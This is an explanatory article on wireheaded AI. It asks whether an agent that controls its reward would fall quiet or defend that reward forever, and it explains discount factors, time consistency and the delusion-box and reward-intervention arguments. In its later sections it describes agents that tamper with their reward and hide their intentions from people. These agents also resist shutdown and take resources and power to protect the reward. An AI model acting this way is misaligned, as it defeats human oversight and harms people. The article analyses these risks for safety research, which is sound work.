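# Time horizon and discounting in whether a wireheaded AI would defend its reward indefinitely

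## What a wireheaded AI is, and the two outcomes in question

A wireheaded AI is a system that has taken control of its reward signal and keeps it high without doing the work its designers wanted the signal to measure. The term comes from neuroscience. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and gave them a lever that sent a small current down the wire. The rats pressed it over and over and neglected almost everything else. *AIs could become reward junkies* (Anders Sandberg and Thomas Moynihan, The Next Web, 2021) gives the rate as 1,920 presses an hour.

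Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, adopted the term "wireheading" because a capable enough AI might find a way to trigger its own reward signal directly. Some expect that such an AI would then stop acting, since it would already have its reward. Others expect it to protect the signal against every threat it can think of, for as long as it can. Much of the disagreement depends on how much the AI values future reward.

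### Reward, return and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action in some environment, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything in between. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that the actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The designers write the rule that computes the reward. In the theory, this rule lies outside the agent, on the assumption that the agent cannot change it at will, and wireheading happens when that assumption fails.

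An agent that looked only at its next reward would play terrible chess. So the theory has the agent maximise a sum over time, the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now and nothing afterward, or get nothing for two steps and then receive 10. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.5 it is worth only 2.5, so the agent takes the 5. Both agents have the facts right and differ only in how much they value delayed reward.

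Many tasks also end, as a game of chess does, and the next one starts afresh. The theory calls such a unit an episode. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward, though not everyone draws the boundary in the same place. On this definition, an episode need not match a conversation. If developers reward a model for a piece of work and then separately reward it for admitting mistakes in that work, the admission belongs to a different episode.

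### Valuing reward and seizing it

Nothing so far implies that the agent *wants* reward. The training algorithm uses reward to shape the agent, which might end up wanting checkmate instead. A reward-seeker is an AI that values reward itself, over and above the task the reward was meant to encourage. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines an agent choosing between eating pizza without getting reward and getting reward without eating pizza. He calls an agent that reliably takes the reward a reward optimizer.

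A reward-seeker that can tamper with its reward signal has an obvious motive to do so. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define this motive precisely. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. An agent has an instrumental goal (a goal it holds as a means to something else) to bring about an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. For a sufficiently capable agent, rewriting the program that computes the reward meets both conditions. In one of their hypothetical cases, a machine that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to design its own update that fixes the reward at its maximum. An agent could also leave the program alone and corrupt the information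 the program receives, as with Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a device through which an agent controls its own inputs.

Some writers use "wireheading" more loosely. Sandberg and Moynihan apply it to a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how much cleaning fluid it uses, and which therefore pours the fluid down the sink. Everitt and colleagues would call that gaming the reward function, because the scoring still works as its designers built it. The robot would be wireheading in the strict sense if it changed the meter that measures its fluid use. It would then no longer need fluid or a sink to get its reward, only continued control of the meter.

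### Whether training would produce a reward-seeker

Whether training produces reward-seekers is contested. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so if a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in the can, the robot will tend to end up caring about trash rather than the button. Once the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would retrain the robot so that it no longer puts trash away.

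Turner had in mind agents that start more or less from nothing, and he noted that he had not analysed what happens when developers begin from a language model. This is a large gap, because a language model has read a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen an idea it already has. Redwood Research gives a further reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Reward-seeking is a single, simple goal that fits every training task, and it doesn't require the extra reasoning an AI would need if it pursued reward only as part of a longer plan. Redwood Research still thinks it is far from certain that such AIs will arise.

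*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence to date on whether a model's behaviour follows what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain way of writing a loop in Python and the company's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were swapped. If each copy then writes the loop the way it believes its grader rewards, that belief is driving the choice. Across a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the gap between the copies in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader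 rewarded honesty or finishing the task. As a check on the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks, and found a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version.

This is evidence that models learn to please graders, but it does not show that they would seize one. The measurement also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same research group, judges that present forms of reward seeking are probably of the first kind, but concedes that all the group's results fit either. The difference matters greatly for wireheading, because an AI that wanted approval only to serve another aim would gain little from a reward signal stuck at its maximum, and its behavior after a takeover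 would depend on that aim. Conclusions about how a wireheaded AI behaves therefore apply only if training produces an AI that wants reward for its own sake, which is an open question.

### Quiescence and permanent defence

Suppose the AI controls its reward signal and has set it as high as it will go. In one outcome, quiescence, the AI has secured its reward and takes no further action to protect it. In the other, permanent defence, it keeps protecting its reward and itself with no planned end.

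The intuition behind quiescence is that a wireheaded AI would be like a satisfied addict, who has what he craves and has lost interest in the rest of the world. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* compares wireheading to a hand reaching into the agent's head and pushing up a counter that determines how satisfied it is. If the counter is already at the top, there seems to be nothing left to do. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a short forum post, asks why a superintelligent machine would turn the world into paperclips when it could just increment the number that records its reward, and suggests that advanced AIs would mostly "brick" themselves, becoming unresponsive and interested in nothing. A contributor to the discussion *AGI and Wireheading* thought such a machine "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict".

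A loose historical example is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that one night it revised them so that "making no errors at all" counted for as much as making new discoveries. Doing nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko did nothing, and Lenat found it idle in the morning.

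An AI that defends its reward permanently resembles an addict who plans ahead. He hides his stash, stays on good terms with his dealer and keeps out of prison, even on a day when he has plenty, because having enough today does not guarantee having enough later. Sandberg and Moynihan point out that a machine addict need not be in a stupor, and they cite Nick Bostrom's conjecture that it might put all its abilities into "reducing the risk of future disruption" to its source of reward. Yampolskiy's collection of scenarios includes a system that subdues or kills everyone because it considers people the most likely reason it would get less than the maximum reward.

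The satisfied addict is a less reliable guide to a wireheaded AI than he seems, because he is quiet partly because the drug dulls him, and a high number in a register need not dull a machine. After Eurisko's idle night, Lenat put the code that judged the program's performance where the program could not modify it. Eurisko had no conception of the next morning, but a program that valued the next day's score and understood what Lenat was likely to do would have had a reason to stop him. The rats also suggest that time horizon matters. They crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, so they would endure pain for immediate reward. Yet they neglected food, and in a 1971 experiment some apparently starved themselves, which ended any chance of future reward.

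An AI that eventually becomes quiescent might still do enormous damage while securing its signal. Once it fell quiet, any people left could switch it off or rebuild around it without a fight.

### Three meanings of "horizon", and three agents

In AI, the "horizon" of an agent or model can mean several things that are easy to confuse. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable models, publishes a "time horizon" as a measure of a model's ability. It is the length of task the model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In training, the horizon is how far ahead the algorithm counts reward when it scores an action, which depends on the length of the episode and on the discount factor the developers choose. An agent's own horizon is the stretch of future time whose reward it cares about.

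Only the agent's own horizon directly determines whether it goes quiet or defends its reward. Ability affects only how well an AI could defend its reward if it had a reason to. A model might complete a job that would take a person a week and still place no value on anything after the job ends, while a much weaker program might value reward for all time and be unable to defend it. The training horizon matters as a possible cause of the agent's own horizon, but γ is a setting in the training code, and the trained model won't necessarily discount the future at the same rate.

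Most cases fit one of three kinds of agent. An on-episode reward-seeker wants reward only in its current episode, so how dangerous it is depends largely on how long it thinks the episode lasts. Redwood Research observes that an AI whose reward arrives after it has built a single training environment will hardly have time to disempower anyone first, whereas an AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode might. The other two agents are beyond-episode reward-seekers, which *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* describes as wanting reward for some larger self, such as every copy of the model that shares the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). One of them discounts future reward by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. The other has γ = 1,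 so it values a reward a million steps away exactly as much as the next one.

At the moment of seizure, all three agents have the same reward, at its maximum. They differ in how much they would give up now to be sure of still having it at step 1,000. The on-episode agent would give up nothing if its episode ends before then. The agent that values all reward equally would give up as much as it would to secure reward at the next step. The discounting agent would give up almost nothing now, but if it is still running at step 999, it will value the reward at step 1,000, which will then be one step away, almost as much as immediate reward.

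## Ways an agent can weight the future

An agent's horizon comes from a rule that assigns a weight to each future reward. The weight can depend on the day k on which the agent is choosing and on the day t on which the reward would arrive, so write it as w(k, t). On day k the agent picks the plan that makes this total as large as possible:

V(k) = w(k, k)·r_k + w(k, k+1)·r_(k+1) + w(k, k+2)·r_(k+2) + …

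Here r_t is the reward on day t, and a "day" can be any time step. Only the proportions between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every plan's total and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

An agent can weight a future day by how far off it is or by its calendar date. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of drinking champagne next September 26, which he might value according to how many weeks away it is or because September 26 is his birthday. The weight changes as the day approaches only if it depends on distance. Most of the differences between weightings come from this distinction.

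### A fixed end and a moving window

An agent with a fixed end counts every reward up to some date m equally and ignores everything later:

w(k, t) = 1 if t ≤ m, and 0 if t > m.

An agent with a moving window of m days counts every reward in the next m days equally, starting from today:

w(k, t) = 1 if t − k < m, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose m is 30 for both agents. On day 1, both give full weight to days 1 to 30 and none to later days. On day 10, the fixed-end agent cares about days 10 to 30, while the window agent cares about days 10 to 39. The window agent now gives full weight to day 35, which it ignored on day 1, while the fixed-end agent still ignores that day.

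The fixed-end agent has a thirty-day horizon only on its first day. If each day brings one unit of reward, it has 30 units ahead of it on day 1, 21 on day 10, one on day 30 and none on day 31. The window agent always has 30 units ahead of it. This affects which improvements are worth making. Suppose an agent can give up 10 units today to gain one extra unit a day from tomorrow. The fixed-end agent gains by making this improvement up to day 19, breaks even on day 20 and loses after that. The window agent gains by making it on any day, because its window always includes 29 more days of the benefit.

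After its end date, the fixed-end agent gives every plan a value of zero, so the weighting gives it no reason either to act or to refrain from acting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on idealised learning agents, defines the value after the end date as zero.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) discusses the choice of horizon for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. He writes that if the designers know how long the agent will run, it is correct to add up the reward until that date. But he says they usually don't know, because people's willingness to keep an agent running depends on how good its outputs are. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) assumes a fixed lifetime for simplicity and says that afterwards "presumably the agent is then retired".

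A moving window needs no end date. Game-playing programs often use one, searching a set number of moves ahead before each move. But a moving window can make an agent keep putting off a reward. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a reward once, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. With a window of two steps, the agent first compares 1/2 now with 2/3 on the next step and decides to wait. On the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. On every step it plans to collect on the next one, so it never collects.

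A longer window doesn't stop the agent from postponing its reward indefinitely. In the same situation, both 30-day agents plan on day 1 to wait until day 30 and collect 30/31. The fixed-end agent does so. On day 2, the window agent's horizon includes day 31, when it could collect 31/32, so it postpones collecting by a day, and it does the same every day after that.

An agent's weighting of the future is time inconsistent if the plan that is best by its weights on one day can stop being best by its weights on a later day, even though everything has gone as the agent expected. The change comes from the weighting rather than from new information.

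AIXI is also time-inconsistent if its horizon moves. A commenter on Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* pointed out that such an agent plans as though its later self will look only as far as the present end date, when it will actually look further. Another commenter replied that AIXI's horizon is configurable, so the problem comes from that setting. Lattimore and Hutter write that serious time inconsistency seems rare among game-playing programs, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting.

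### Geometric discounting

Geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, is the weighting by the discount factor γ that the return already uses:

w(k, t) = γ^(t−k).

At γ = 0.9, a geometric agent gives day 20 a weight of 0.135 on day 1 and 0.349 on day 10, compared with 1 for an immediate reward. Its weights on all the remaining days grow by the same factor, about 2.6. Since only the proportions between weights matter, its ranking of plans does not change. The agent therefore keeps to its plans even though its horizon moves along with it, as a window does.

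Hutter interprets geometric discounting in terms of an agent's chance of survival. If the agent has a probability γ of surviving each step, its chance of surviving n steps is γ^n. An agent that weights rewards by its chance of living to collect them therefore discounts geometrically. At γ = 0.99, it has a 1% chance of ending at each step and lasts 100 steps on average. In general, the average is 1/(1−γ) steps.

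If the discount factor is interpreted as the probability that the agent continues to the next step, that probability is the same whatever the agent does. If an agent could lower its risk of ending by being careful, that risk would belong in its model of the world, where its actions can affect it. Lattimore and Hutter mention a proposal to put all such risks into the environment and do without an explicit discount. An agent with a fixed γ = 0.99 can't increase the weight it gives to step 1,000 by making itself safer.

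Hutter was not satisfied with geometric discounting. It spares the designer from choosing a lifetime m, but, as he writes, "Every damping introduces a time scale". Choosing γ sets that scale at 1/(1−γ), which is just as arbitrary as m.

That time scale is one measure of the effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry most of the weight. Definitions differ. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) counts the steps that hold half of the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ) for geometric discounting, and calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an adjustable fraction for the weight left out, and leaving out 1% gives a much longer horizon than leaving out half.

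| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 46,050 |

The first 1/(1−γ) steps hold a little under two-thirds of the weight in each case. The three measures differ by a factor of about seven at most, while raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies each of them by about a hundred. For most purposes, the agent's γ matters much more than the choice of measure.

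All these figures are in steps, so 10,000 steps is less than three hours if a step takes a second and about 27 years if it takes a day. The horizon stays the same length as the agent ages, so at γ = 0.9999 an agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead on its millionth step, as it did on its first. Hutter points out that a fixed effective horizon is a limitation for a general-purpose agent, because any such horizon is too short for some task. Five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. Setting γ to 1 removes the discount, but the total weight becomes infinite, so the undiscounted agent needs a different treatment.

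### Hyperbolic discounting

Experiments on people tend to find that a day's delay matters a great deal if it starts today and very little if it starts in a month. Hyperbolic discounting captures this:

w(k, t) = 1 / (1 + κ(t − k)).

The constant κ (kappa) sets how steeply the weights fall, and a smaller κ makes the agent more far-sighted. With κ = 1, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value, while delaying it from 19 days ahead to 20 lowers its value by only about 5%.

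Suppose an agent with κ = 1 can have a reward of 100 on day 20 or 108 on day 21. On day 1 it gives day 20 a weight of 1/20 and day 21 a weight of 1/21. The 100 is worth 5.00 and the 108 is worth 5.14, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. On day 10 the weights are 1/11 and 1/12. The 100 is now worth 9.09 and the 108 is worth 9.00, so the agent prefers the smaller, earlier reward. Its information and the rewards haven't changed, but the weight on day 20 has grown more than the weight on day 21 as both days came closer.

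Lattimore and Hutter cite a finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The formula with κ = 1 gives the same reversal. Strotz recognised the pattern in everyday resolutions, such as a smoker's plan to quit after the weekend or a saver's plan to start next month.

Hyperbolic weights are also awkward because they fall so slowly that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising each weight to a power slightly greater than 1, which makes the sum finite and keeps the agent's behaviour similar.

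### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter wanted a weighting with no built-in time scale. One candidate makes the weight fall as a power of the date:

w(k, t) = t^(−α), with α greater than 1.

The day k on which the agent is choosing doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so each weight depends only on the date, counted from when the agent started, and never changes. Even so, the agent becomes more far-sighted as it gets older.

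The quadratic discount 1/(t(t+1)), a close relative of α = 2, is the easiest case to calculate. Hutter's 2006 paper shows that an agent on day k with this weighting has half of its remaining weight on the next k days, counting today. That covers days 10 to 19 for an agent on day 10, and days 1,000 to 1,999 for an agent on day 1,000. On day 1, a reward on day 20 is worth about 0.5% as much as an immediate one, but by day 10 it is worth 26% as much. Hutter finds this appealing because people seem to behave similarly. He suggests that someone aged k years doesn't usually plan more than about the next k years.

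A power curve flattens out over time. Under the quadratic discount, day 1 has three times the weight of day 2, day 10 has 1.2 times the weight of day 11, and day 1,000 has only 0.2% more weight than day 1,001. An agent that has reached day 1,000 therefore weights the next day almost as heavily as the current one.

How fast the horizon grows depends on the exponent α. At α = 1.1, half of the remaining weight falls within about a thousand times the agent's present age. The discount 1/(t·ln²t) falls even more slowly, and its horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age. The horizon can also grow more slowly than the agent's age. The thesis lists a discount of e^(−√t)/√t, for which half the remaining weight lies within about 14 days on day 100 and about 139 days on day 10,000.

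Hutter favoured the universal discount, which weights time step t by 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the number t. The horizon this produces grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A round number such as 1,000,000 has a shorter description than most of its neighbours, so rewards at that step count for more. He preferred this discount because a designer can imitate any more short-sighted one by scaling down the rewards. In 2003 he wrote that the choice of horizon might be of marginal importance, provided it was long enough, or might turn out to be central to planning in any AI system.

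Power and hyperbolic discounting use nearly the same curve, but a power discount measures time from the agent's first day, while hyperbolic discounting measures it from today. A hyperbolic agent is therefore always at the steepest part of the curve, whereas a power-discounting agent's position depends on its starting date. If every restart reset a power-discounting agent's day count to 1, its horizon would return to its shortest length each time.

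### Which agents keep to their plans

The choice between a reward of 100 on day 20 and one of 108 on day 21 also tests the other weightings. The table uses a 20-day moving window, so on day 1 the window includes the first reward but not the second.

| Weighting | Choice on day 1 | Choice on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end on day 30 | 108 | 108 |
| Moving window of 20 days | 100 | 108 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
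| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 108 | 100 |
| Quadratic, 1/(t(t+1)) | 100 | 100 |

The moving window and the hyperbolic discount both make an agent change its mind, but in opposite directions. The hyperbolic agent grows impatient as the rewards approach, while the window agent gives up the reward of 100 it had planned to take because a better one has entered its window.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a weighting is time consistent if and only if the weights used on any later day equal the day-1 weights for the remaining days, multiplied by a single constant. Suppose the ratio between the weights of day 20 and day 21 changed between day 1 and day 10. Then a reward on day 20 and a reward on day 21 could balance exactly by the day-1 weights but not by the day-10 weights. A slight change to one of them would make the agent prefer one reward on day 1 and the other on day 10.

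Agents with a fixed end date or a power discount keep to their plans, because the weights they give to future rewards depend only on the date and never change. Geometric weights do change, but all by the same factor, so agents that use them keep to their plans too. Strotz showed that among weightings that depend only on delay, only geometric discounting has this property. He gave the example of someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. Under a constant discount rate, the two years have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so the person keeps to the plan. Strotz also discussed what people who foresee their own change of mind might do, such as binding themselves in advance.

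Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the reward an agent loses by changing its plans, as judged on day 1, is limited by how much its weights differ from one day to the next. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore can't cause serious trouble, and neither can cutting the discount off far enough ahead. At γ = 0.9, an agent that ignores everything more than 100 steps ahead leaves out about 0.003% of the total weight. The moving window on its own does cause trouble, because it gives full weight to the day just inside its edge and none to the day just outside.

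*Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting on a simulated agent that already knew how its small environment worked, and the agent behaved as the theory predicts. This confirms the mathematics for agents that maximise a stated formula, but a trained model may not do that.

The theorem also limits how an agent can become more far-sighted. Suppose a geometric agent has γ = 0.9 through day 9 and γ = 0.99 from day 10 onward. Through day 9 it plans to take the 100 on day 20, because it discounts the 108 a day later to 97.2. From day 10 it discounts the 108 only to 106.9, so it waits. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* describes an agent like this as pursuing a different objective at each step. The quadratic agent also looks further ahead as it ages, but it carries out its earlier plans because its day 1 weights already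 included the longer horizon.

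## The argument that a far-sighted agent never stops defending

A wireheaded agent already receives the highest reward it can get, so any argument that it would defend that reward indefinitely must rest on future rewards. Since 2011, researchers have made this argument in several forms, from a formal one about an idealised agent to an informal one about the systems AI companies may soon build. The oldest version concerns an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

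### An agent that can edit its own inputs

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an agent modelled on AIXI that can change its own inputs. The agent's world consists of an inner environment, which contains the designers' task, and a delusion box between that environment and the agent's senses. At every step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a short program to the box. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation, including the reward.

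A reward-maximising agent will program the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box yields 1 with probability P and, at worst, nothing otherwise. Ignoring the box yields r̄ with probability P and, at best, 1 otherwise. Using it is therefore better whenever

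P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is 91% sure. The calculation assumes the worst case for using the box and the best case for ignoring it, so either agent may well start earlier.

The box also undermines goals other than reward. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined by what it observes would use the box to show itself that goal achieved, and that an agent built to predict its inputs would use it to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use, since it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes avoiding the problem by defining the agent's goal over its learned model of the world instead of over its inputs. An agent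 that wants the room to be clean, according to its own best model, gains nothing from a picture of a clean room. A reward-seeker lacks this protection because its reward is an input.

The box changes only the reward in each observation. Ring and Orseau note that the agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and still receives the rest of the observation, so it can keep watching for threats.

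### Why it behaves like a survival machine

With only the delusion box, the agent cannot die, so it has nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then make it mortal by placing its code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite the code and so determines what runs at the next step. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 on each step when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Their Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent.

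The conditions simplify the world a good deal. The code can be only one of two programs: the original agent, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The agent's observations must have room for everything the inner environment reports, so that the agent can overwrite the reward without losing any of that information. The agent must also already know how its environment works. The argument then takes four steps.

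1. Both agents weight the future in the same way, so they will behave alike if they score every step alike.
2. Suppose the agent's code is still the original. The optimal agent has the box report 1, because nothing could be better. An agent that received less would not be optimal, so it would not be the agent in question. Intact code therefore means a reward of 1.
3. Suppose instead that the reward is 1. If something had replaced the code, the simpleton would be running and the reward would be 0. A reward of 1 therefore means intact code.
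4. The reward is 1 on exactly the steps when the survival agent scores 1, so every plan is worth the same to both agents, and they choose the same plans.

Ring and Orseau call this an argument, not a proof, and describe it as a special case with a more general meaning. They think it reasonable to assume that an agent that still has to learn about its environment would end up behaving similarly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the delusion box are formally written but not complete proofs.

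Step 3 depends heavily on the restriction to two programs. Suppose the agent could also become a third program that did nothing except hold the reward at 1. The survival agent would resist, because its code would no longer be the original. The reinforcement learning agent would have no objection as long as nothing threatened the box. If there were threats, the simple program might lose the box, and the agent would do better to stay as it was. So in a more realistic world the two agents are no longer exactly equivalent, but the reinforcement learning agent still has a reason to remain capable for as long as it is in danger.

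A survival agent can protect itself without fighting. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a mortal agent might reach a safe state. They also describe a survival agent that settles into a narrow routine. In one example environment, a certain action deletes the agent's code for a single step. Once the agent considers that environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, even if the danger has since disappeared. Such an agent could look inactive from the outside, even though it avoids the action to protect itself.

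An agent doesn't need to value the entire future to defend itself indefinitely. The agent in Statement 6 has a moving window of m steps, though Ring and Orseau note that their discussion also holds for more general weightings. If the window is 30 days, the agent never cares about a reward two months away. But losing its code on any day would mean losing about a month of reward, so it protects itself every day. Unlike an agent with a fixed end, it never reaches a day when it has less to lose.

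A short window changes which threats the agent prepares for. If an agent values only the next 30 days of reward and learns of a danger 60 days away that takes 45 days to prepare for, it does nothing for the first 30 days because the danger lies outside its window. When the danger enters the window, only 30 days remain, which is too few to prepare. An agent that valued all future reward would have started in time.

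### From tampering to a fortress

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to discover the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain how an agent would come to suspect that it could control its reward, and they conclude that it would try to. Their example is a "magic box" that accurately displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it then has a reason to control what the camera sees.

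Cohen explained the paper's six assumptions in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them are the reasons the agent would run the experiment. A sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people can. It plans rationally, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer justifies the effort. It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers would prefer, and the test takes little effort. Cohen expects the assumption about bias to fail for an agent that only plays chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "I am on Earth, and a computer is simulating a chess game". An agent that does economically useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the second idea adds little complexity.

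The other two assumptions concern power. One is that, with a rich enough set of actions, it is probably possible to gain control of whatever threatens the reward. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any winnable contest. Cohen argues that an agent that only hacked its reward could expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would also need to secure itself against them.

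The agent keeps defending its reward even after people can no longer interfere. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that more energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, whether an asteroid, cosmic rays or meddling humans. The agent would therefore compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth. Cohen calls the result an "ever-more-secure fortress" in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. When one of the hosts in the interview doubted that an agent would bother about a comet, Cohen replied that if an agent can cut the risk to its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will act to do so. That improvement is worth up to about eleven months of maximum reward to an agent that values all million years equally.

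None of the six assumptions specifies how far ahead the agent looks, but the horizon affects how much the agent loses by running the test. If an agent cares about only its next five rewards, using up one of them on a test is a large loss, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way. He says the conclusion depends on the agent's having "fairly long time horizons".

### Reward until the end of time

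Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to the general-purpose agents that AI companies are trying to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* shares an author, Cohen, with the 2022 paper and cites its result for theoretical support, so it does not independently confirm that result. The argument begins with a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. The training can work well until the cub becomes an adult grizzly and realises that it can simply take the fish. In this analogy, the fish stands for an AI's reward, which is a value in a computer's memory.

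People would probably watch an AI too closely during training for it to tamper with its reward. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it might still reason about the possibility later. If it understood how its training worked, it could see that with every past success, something wrote a high number to a particular memory location. It could then infer that writing the number itself would work just as well. It would no longer need to satisfy human requests, and could receive the maximum reward at every step instead of only when it completed a task.

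They argue that because the training procedure maximises the sum of expected rewards "from now to the end of times", the best policy also prevents people from ever turning off the computer or stopping the tampering. The computer would need electricity and replacement parts indefinitely, so the AI might want control over much of the economy. If people discovered the tampering too early, they would shut the AI down, so it would behave well and hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over.

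Earlier in the same paper, Bengio and colleagues describe modern agents as trained to maximise a sum of rewards that may be discounted. A discounted sum also runs to the end of time, but its distant rewards can be worth almost nothing, so their phrase leaves open how strongly the far future would motivate the AI. They also assume that the trained agent wants what the training procedure maximises. They report that current AI models have shown weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios that researchers engineered for the purpose. This bears on whether an AI would seize its reward, but it is little evidence of whether the AI would keep defending it.

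### The four premises

The three versions share an argument with four premises:

1. Reward arrives step by step, and the agent can still lose the rewards that are to come.
2. The agent gives some weight to rewards at later steps.
3. Some action available to the agent lowers its risk of losing them.
4. That action costs the agent less reward than it saves.

When all four premises hold at a given step, the agent does better by defending its reward than by leaving it undefended. Even an agent with a 30-day window will therefore defend its reward forever if the premises hold at every step.

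An agent whose reward register reads 1 today can still lose reward later, because that reading supplies only today's reward. An interviewer asked Cohen whether the agent, instead of defending its reward, could edit its memory to forget every time it had received less than the maximum. Cohen answered that this would not bring more reward under any model of the world consistent with the agent's experience. An agent compares plans by the goal it has when it chooses, and by that goal, forgetting a loss doesn't undo it.

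Whether an agent avoids death can also depend on where zero falls on its reward scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied agents like AIXI, whose probabilities for what they will observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it would observe nothing and do nothing. They prove that, for such an agent, death is worth the same as receiving a reward of 0 forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, makes the agent seek death instead, although shifting every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change behaviour.

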